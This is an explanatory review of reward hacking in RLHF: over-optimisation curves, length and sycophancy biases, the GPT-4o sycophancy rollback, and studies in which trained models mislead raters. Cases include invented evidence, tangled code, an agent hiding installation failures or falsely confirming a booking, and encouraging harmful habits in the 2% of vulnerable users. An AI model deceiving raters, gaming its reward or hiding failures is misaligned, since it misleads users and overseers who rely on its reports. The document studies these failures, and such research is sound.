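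Larger reward models push the peak further out and make it higher. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model while β fell steadily, and the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Larger policies performed better at the start and had less to gain, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

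One prompt from these experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge". The best of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was an explanation that a pothole is a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave this 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge. A single riddle is much noisier than an average over many prompts, but this one illustrates that the gold score is also a stand-in for what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people want, such as when raters see only part of the evidence.

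Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing high scorers then partly means choosing lucky ones, so only a fraction of the apparent gain is real: Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(noise)]. With equal variances, half of the gain is real, and the true value never goes down.

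Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which should help with this by keeping the policy near familiar outputs, had only a modest effect. At any given distance from the original policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, so it worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

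Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty also has a theoretical limit, which depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If such errors are extremely rare (a light-tailed distribution), relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach ever higher true value. If they are less rare (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies can get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is reassuring for RLHF as practised at the time. But light tails are not always enough. A pass-or-fail score has no very large errors, yet the worked example still goes wrong because the verifier's mistakes are concentrated on one strategy. How well the penalty works in instruction following therefore has to be measured, and such measurements exist for models trained on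 constraint checkers.

Work since 2025 supports the rise and fall, but not as a universal law. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that for best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout, as it does in the worked example. Once a team using best-of-n has seen quality clearly peak, further optimisation won't lead to a second, better peak. But quality that falls at first may still rise later.

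The 2026 work by Aouad and colleagues adds the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In their model the gain in true reward can be no larger than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers and p is the share of them that suit a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, sets the limit. A team with few comparisons therefore gains nothing from a large KL budget and risks over-optimising, while a team with many wastes them if it keeps the budget tight. The returns to data are poor. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

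Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, and the predicted curve fitted the results closely. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The experiments involved no people, and they tested selection among answers from a fixed model, not training.

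The same pattern appears with rubrics. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when gold peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy score, which the training was optimising, had reached 72%, but gold had fallen a few points below its peak. About 360 further steps of training had made the model slightly worse. In a science run, gold fell by 22 points.

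### Which shortcut, and when

Someone has to supply the behaviours, the error rates or the fitted constants for all of these formulas. The worked example, for instance, assumed the near-empty strategy from the start. No one could have used the formulas to predict the answer "China" or a boat circling a lagoon.

The number of errors a verifier makes does not show which ones training will exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* compared repairs to a verifier that removed equal numbers of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. This gap suggests that the number of errors is the wrong measure, and that some errors are much easier than others to exploit across many prompts. Researchers also disagree about where the exploits come from. Some think that training is fairly robust to a verifier's errors, and that a model that hacks learned to do so in earlier training.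 Others think that reinforcement learning amplifies a slight existing tendency to hack.

The timing of reward hacking is a little more tractable. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) planted loopholes of varying complexity in a set of maths problems and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. The model exploited the simplest loophole within a few steps and took longer to exploit the more complicated ones, but it ended up with nearly full reward in every version.

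Forecasting the onset of hacking from the model alone, before training starts, would be useful. The tilting formula suggests that a model which already hacks more should reach the onset sooner. *SimHack* (2026) found that some such policies instead took much longer to reach the point where hacking dominated, while others that hardly hacked before training quickly discovered an exploit and amplified it. The same starting policy could also reach that point at very different times under different training recipes. The tilting formula doesn't predict this timing because it only describes where training would settle.

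Monitoring the model during training works better. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed the model at regular checkpoints. On average, the probe's reading crossed a warning level around step 124, and sustained hacking began around step 164. That leaves about 40 steps in which to stop a run. The readings predicted how much the model would hack, but not how. The researchers also needed a true reward to compare with the proxy to know that hacking had begun.

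Without such a comparison, even a complete log of the training run can't show whether the model is hacking. Moya and colleagues imagine two cases with the same model and verifier. In one, every answer the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training doesn't depend on whether accepted answers are correct, so the prompts, outputs, verdicts and updates have the same distribution in both cases. A monitor that uses only the log is therefore equally likely to flag hacking in either case.

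## What human raters reward besides following the instruction

Human raters can judge things that no simple program checks, such as whether a summary would tell a tenant that the smoke alarms are missing. But they also tend to favour traits that nobody asked for, such as length and agreement with the person asking. Even a bias too small to notice in the ratings can change the trained model a great deal.

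### How a small tilt grows

The standard formula for turning the scores of two answers into the probability P that a rater prefers A to B is known as the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting the reward model uses it in reverse, to get from recorded choices to scores:

r(A) − r(B) = log[P / (1 − P)]

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that follow an instruction equally well, but one answer in each pair opens by praising the user's idea. If raters pick that answer 55% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices exactly scores it log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20 points, higher than the other.

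Under exponential tilting with a KL weight of b, training on that gap multiplies the odds that the model praises the user by exp(0.20 / b). If 20% of its answers contained praise before training, the share rises to 23% at b = 1, 41% at b = 0.2, 65% at b = 0.1 and 93% at b = 0.05. At the lowest of these weights, a slight rater preference for praise would produce a model that praises the user almost every time.

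In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief. They prove that weak optimisation increases it if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the formula describes the raters accurately, that difference in reward equals log[P / (1 − P)], averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer.

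Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons. Their average reward is still slightly lower than that of corrections, because the absurd answers lose so heavily. In this example, very weak optimisation would make agreement rarer, but any KL weight below about 10 would make it more common, because the model can drop the absurd answers and keep the plausible ones.

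Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, where the reward models favoured correction. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters. The researchers used different system prompts to produce the two kinds of answer, so some of the gap in scores may come from an encouraging style rather than from agreement.

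### Length and confidence

The best-known measurements of length bias date from 2023 and used models much weaker than today's. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. Raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. This preference was mild, but when a reward model was trained on these choices, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question.

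The reward model exaggerated the tilt toward longer answers because length was easy to learn. Its confidence was low on most training pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. The praise example leaves out this step because it assumes the reward model fits the raters perfectly.

Reinforcement learning then increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and still only 15% of the gain remained. On a set of technical questions, where answers were already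 near the length limit, more than half of the gain did not come from length.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary training. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour length too. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, even though those answers were longer. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

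Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to take length out of the reward. Their reward model gives each answer a quality score q and a length score l, and the sum q + l has to predict the raters' choices. Training also adds the cost

|correlation of q with length| − correlation of l with length,

which pushes q to ignore length and l to track it. Reinforcement learning then uses q alone.

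This reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students compared answers of similar length and preferred models trained this way to models trained with a simple length penalty. Still, the new reward model did worse than chance on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter answer, which are the pairs where length is most misleading. It was right on 45% of them, up from 39%.

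Confidence seems to matter less, although the evidence is also old. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. No feature, including assertiveness, changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. An effect of that size would still matter, given what a five-point tilt did in the praise example.

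### Formatting and public votes

Formatting is hard to separate from length, because answers with many headings and lists also tend to be long. A well-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that Meta had optimised this version for conversation and that it was not publicly available.

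LMArena responded by releasing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental model consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

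The fall from 2nd to 32nd suggests that tuning for votes can greatly affect a model's rank. It doesn't isolate the effect of formatting, because length, layout and emoticons all changed together and the two versions may have differed in other ways. The votes also don't show that the experimental version was worse at following instructions. The clearest harm was to anyone who used the leaderboard to choose a model and then got a different one.

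LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference, and promised to update its policies to support fair and reproducible evaluations. Such policies can clarify which model people are voting on without changing what voters like.

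### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. To test what happens when the two conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that also explained the mistake, so bare corrections may lose partly because they are less helpful. For the hardest misconceptions, however, it still scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time.

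Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage, so human preferences were probably not the only cause.

A more recent study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. The researchers took answers from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters in five countries, and used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

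| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena have similar averages, but a model would learn very different things from them about how to respond to users who are wrong on a moral question. A team that checked only the average would miss this. The figures do not control for other differences between answers. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from different models, so the more agreeable answer could also have been better in other ways. The HH-RLHF choices date from 2022.

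### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and later, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the clicks, so it is unclear how much the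 clicks contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. This is much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged, so a model that had learned to please users would likely do well.

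Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive test results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT wrote them as asked, and someone who really had an eating disorder might well have clicked thumbs-up.

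By Sunday, OpenAI could see that ChatGPT was not behaving as it had wanted. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could catch advice people later regret, but it would still miss harmful advice they remain happy with.

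### Choosing how to collect ratings

When Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between a persuasive falsehood and an explained correction without fact-checking tools, the workers usually chose the correction but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. A training team could use experts instead, who should do better on such questions but may still like long or confident answers. An expert who shares the user's mistake may also prefer the answer that repeats it.

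Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when raters wrote the prompts themselves, because they are more likely to share the beliefs in the prompt. ChatGPT users, for example, rate responses to their own prompts when they click the thumbs-up button. Separate raters would be less likely to share those beliefs, but they would also know less about what the user intended. A written statement of the intent, like the one for the building manager, would give them some of that information.

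Christiano and colleagues found that comparing answers helps raters stay consistent, but comparisons can hide failures that both answers share. If two summaries both leave out the missing smoke alarms, a rater may choose the friendlier one, which trains the reward model only to favor friendliness. Absolute scores let the rater fail both summaries, but one rater may give six out of ten to a summary that another would give eight. A team can combine the two methods by asking raters which answer is better and whether each one meets the request.

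When raters judge a whole answer at once, a pleasant tone can make up for a missed requirement. This is less likely when they answer a separate question about each requirement, such as whether a summary has three bullet points, includes every hazard and gives the right inspection date. But separate questions take longer and cover only the requirements somebody listed. Raters who like an answer may also score its parts generously, and the team still has to decide how much each part counts.

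No method of controlling length has worked everywhere. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. For technical questions, this produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model predicted raters' choices with only 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance. Subtracting a penalty for length stopped the reward from improving at all on two of their three datasets. The method in *ODIN* needs no penalty tuning, but the paper tests it only on length, and it requires a trait that a team can measure. A team can at least compare finished models at similar average lengths, which needs no retraining.

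### Traits that users want

Users may want some of the traits that raters favour. A longer answer can contain more useful information, and a model should agree with users when they are right. Chatbot Arena's voters may simply have liked the emoticons. OpenAI also noted that a single default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. Correcting for every one of these preferences could therefore make a model worse.

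A team can check whether raters' preference for a trait is a problem by looking at cases where the trait does not serve the intent. If the building manager asks for fewer than 60 words, a 90-word summary should not earn a higher reward for its extra detail. Nor should an answer earn more for agreeing with a user who is wrong, or for sounding confident when the evidence is unclear. If raters stop favouring the trait in these cases, it was probably a sign of quality in the others, but if they still favour it, the model can learn to exploit the preference.

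A model can learn the wrong rule even from ratings that are each correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset make valid claims, a model may learn that agreeing with users is good in general. They recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims and reweighting the data before training.

Some people want agreement even when they are wrong. Someone who asks whether a business plan will work has asked for a judgment, but they may enjoy praise just as much as someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview. Both might click thumbs-up on a flattering reply, so we can't tell from the click alone which of them got what they asked for.

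## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead raters

A rater who likes long or flattering answers may still notice when one is wrong. Training on approval would do more damage if it also made wrong answers harder to recognise, because ratings would then rise while the model did not improve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known evidence that this happens. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argued that faults in the training setup may explain much of that evidence.

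### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues distinguished three rewards. The true reward is whether an answer is correct, and the human reward is whether a rater with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the rater, and the only one the model learns from. A model can exploit a training reward in ways that anybody would spot, as with the one-word chapter "China". The researchers wanted to know whether a model that exploits the training reward could also mislead human raters.

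The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes a full suite of tests, 34 on average. For QuALITY, the researchers trained one model against a reward model built from human judgments on that task and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, they had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the suite.

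The researchers then had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the reading test, 35 raters had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' judgments that were wrong | False approvals |
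|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

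Raters made more mistakes after the model was trained, but carelessness doesn't explain the increase, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people don't explain the increase either. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters.

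Before training, the reading model's wrong answers often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for one answer and then the other. After training, they invented evidence that supported the chosen answer and argued for it consistently. In one case, the model made up statistics about open-access journals, and a rater cited them as a reason for agreeing with its answer. On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on their own tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

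When the researchers trained models on the true reward as a control, correctness improved and false approvals increased far less. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning alone.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this experiment, but when they reran the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

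The reward model was at a greater disadvantage because it received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. It could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether a quotation was real. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions none of this. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues does list the reward model's inputs, without the passage, but readers could easily miss it.

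For the setup with the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. As the reward increased, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

This is good evidence that a model given the passage would have learned to read it, but weaker evidence about what caused the hacking. When the researchers shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, so by their definition the hacking had already stopped. The older model or one of the smaller changes must have played some part. In their summary, the researchers attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text, which is a stronger claim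 than this test supports.

The verdict also depends on the definition. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance closely resembles the original finding, in which people's approval rose and correctness barely changed. The rerun had no raters, and only they could have shown whether the new model's arguments were misleading. It also covered only one of the three setups, because each run used eight high-end processors for about three days and the researchers had a small academic budget.

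They did not retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read, in which case the style was partly an accident of the settings.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design. They argued that raters with little time cannot check a long article either, and that the judges in an earlier study of the same reading test had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways of checking an argument. The raters in the 2024 experiment could also look up a quotation, even though three minutes was far too short to read the passage, so the reward model had less information than the raters it stood in for.

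The critique does not invalidate the human ratings, since real people did accept more wrong answers after training. But the 24-point rise in false approvals came from a model that mostly could not find the right answer and a grader that could not recognise one, so it is not an estimate of RLHF's usual effect.

### Why a partial view rewards appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, have a theory that accounts for both results. They assume that a rater sees only part of what an agent did and guesses the rest. With enough comparisons, RLHF then rewards the value that the rater infers. Let J̃ be the average inferred value and J\* the average true value. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the agent's work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

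J̃ = J\* + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose training finds a policy that looks better than the best possible policy but is actually worse. Its apparent performance J̃ is higher and its true performance J\* is lower, so E⁺ − E⁻, the rater's overestimation minus underestimation, must be larger. Either the rater overestimates more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the agent has reduced the rater's underestimation in a way that made its work worse, which they call overjustification, or both.

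Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with childhood chores in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. In overjustification, the child keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it, which slows the cleaning and interrupts their television.

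Lang and colleagues give a software version of the couch example. An agent installs a driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install a second program. The attempt succeeds half the time, gaining 10 points, and otherwise loses 5. The agent can also suppress the error message, in which case a failure loses 6 points instead of 5. The rater sees only a log. If the log mentions only the driver, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the second program.

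| After installing the driver, the agent | True value | Value the rater infers |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| tries the second program and reports any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries the second program and hides any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Hiding failures scores best even though the rater is already suspicious. Reporting them would score higher only if the rater were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

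In their second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, unless the agent prints a long report that the user doesn't want to read. A success is worth 5, a failure is worth −1, and the report lowers the value of a success by 1. The chance of success is again one half, so installing quietly is worth 2 on average and installing with the report is worth 1.5. But the quiet installation never gets the best score, whatever the rater believes about an empty log. If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log means success, the quiet installation seems to be worth −0.25 on average, so training favours the report. If the rater puts that chance above 30%, the agent scores best by installing nothing and letting the rater believe it may have succeeded.

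Overjustification is usually the milder failure. Filan suggests that a developer who worries about an agent's mistakes might even welcome overjustification, because it keeps people informed.

In the reading experiment, an invented quotation worked like the hidden error message. A reward model could distinguish it from a real one only if it had the passage. But Lang and colleagues describe a policy that perfectly maximises the inferred value. Their theorem cannot predict whether a real run would reach that policy, or how quickly, which may be why the rerun with missing text did not reproduce the original decline.

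Training can still fail when the grader sees everything, if the grader is not good enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge read the whole written solution and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. With no help for the judge, the trained model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77%. The judge was a language model, so the result doesn't show how soon human raters would be fooled, but they can also miss a mistake in a proof after reading every line.

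### Users who rate their own conversations

Paid raters usually judge conversations between a model and somebody else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead studied training on feedback from the users themselves. Other language models simulated the users and gave Llama 3 8B a thumbs-up or thumbs-down over repeated rounds of training. In their later critique of the reading experiment, Carroll and his coauthors accept that training on user feedback can teach a model to mislead.

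In one task, a user asked the agent to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the agent mentioned the error, so the agent learned to tell them the booking had gone through. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

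In another task, users sought support for harmful habits such as drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded the agent for encouraging these habits, it learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. It identified them from descriptions of their character, even when those descriptions didn't call them gullible.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are vulnerable approve only of encouragement, and everyone else approves only of sound advice. An agent that gives everyone sound advice earns 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone earns 2%. An agent that can tell the groups apart earns 100%. That two-point gain would be easy to overlook on a dashboard, but training can still find it. The average also hides the harm from anyone testing the finished model. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the agent's scores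 on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before.

Paid annotation offers some protection against models learning to mislead raters. The model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues note that this protection disappears when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because what they write reveals something about them. Annotators can also follow written guidelines, whereas users can give feedback for any reason.

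The experiment used simulated users, so it shows what training does with exploitable feedback, but not how many people would give such feedback. Data from real users suggest that some do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their picture of reality, had a higher thumbs-up rate than conversations overall. The study did not train a model on these ratings, but a reward model trained on them could learn the same preference.

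Meta has trained on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, as about one message in a thousand did. In a live test, the version trained most heavily on this reward received hearts 28% more often, but its tone became more bubbly and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When optimised too far, models started ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. This is reward hacking, but it doesn't mislead anyone about whether the chatbot did its job.

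A model can also score better on a reward model without appealing more to the people whose preferences the reward model is meant to predict. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot that Meta optimised for engagement. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time. When Meta released it, the share of people engaging hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Users' behaviour revealed the problem in that case, but it would be less likely to reveal a false flight confirmation, which users may believe until they reach the airport. One response is to delay ratings, which *RLHS* (2025) tests on simulated purchases.

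### What persuades raters

Studies since 2025 have mostly measured how people respond to persuasive answers, without training a model on their responses. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Those who had been right alone resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they saw no supporting source, but only 35% of the time when they judged that a cited source supported the advice. Physicians also adopted correct advice more often when they judged that a citation supported it, 77% of the time compared with 34%. The comparison sorts answers by how physicians rated the sources, so the cited answers may have been more convincing in other ways. The pattern is still a bad sign for any training signal that rewards answers for appearing to have evidence, since the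 reading model had learned to invent evidence.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave hard science problems to people who could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem. Half of the model's answers were wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised overall acceptance from 57% to 66%. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 75%, while acceptance of wrong ones, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, rose from about 53% to 58%. The researchers conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, but the larger rise for correct answers makes the evidence more mixed. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, the five-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance.

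Raters may also become less strict as they work. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. They merged the separate criteria into a few overall impressions and over time came to accept speculation as "good enough". They also reported overwhelming mental effort, so a team that wants more careful ratings may need to ask for fewer.

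*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is closer to the original dispute because it compares a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating. In a test with marketplace products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. This result, from a different task, supports the general worry that training on approval teaches models to mislead, although satisfaction with a sales assistant is a looser proxy than a judgment of whether an answer is correct.

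### When approval can be trusted

Approval is good evidence that an answer is right when raters can check the facts that determine whether it is. Suppose an agent summarizes a building manager's inspection report and leaves out the missing smoke alarms. A rater who has the report and enough time to read it can see the omission, but a tenant who sees only the summary might approve of it for being short and friendly. If the agent says it has emailed every household, the rater needs the record of sent messages, because the agent's account looks the same whether or not the emails went out.

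The model also needs a realistic way to succeed. If the software gives the agent only the first page of the inspection report, better raters won't help it find a hazard on page four, and training can only improve how complete the summary sounds. A team can check for this before training by having a person do the model's job and the grader's job with exactly the inputs each will receive. In the reading experiment, a person doing this would have noticed the shortened passages within a few questions.

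Human approval is less trustworthy when the model has information about who is judging it. An average over all users is then especially uninformative, so the team has to look separately at the users who are easiest to please or mislead, even if they make up only 2% of the total.

Even raters who were reliable before a model was trained need testing again afterwards, using the trained model's outputs and independently established answers. The programming raters were wrong about 31% of the original model's programs and 46% of the trained model's, so a team that relied on the first figure would have overestimated their accuracy after training.

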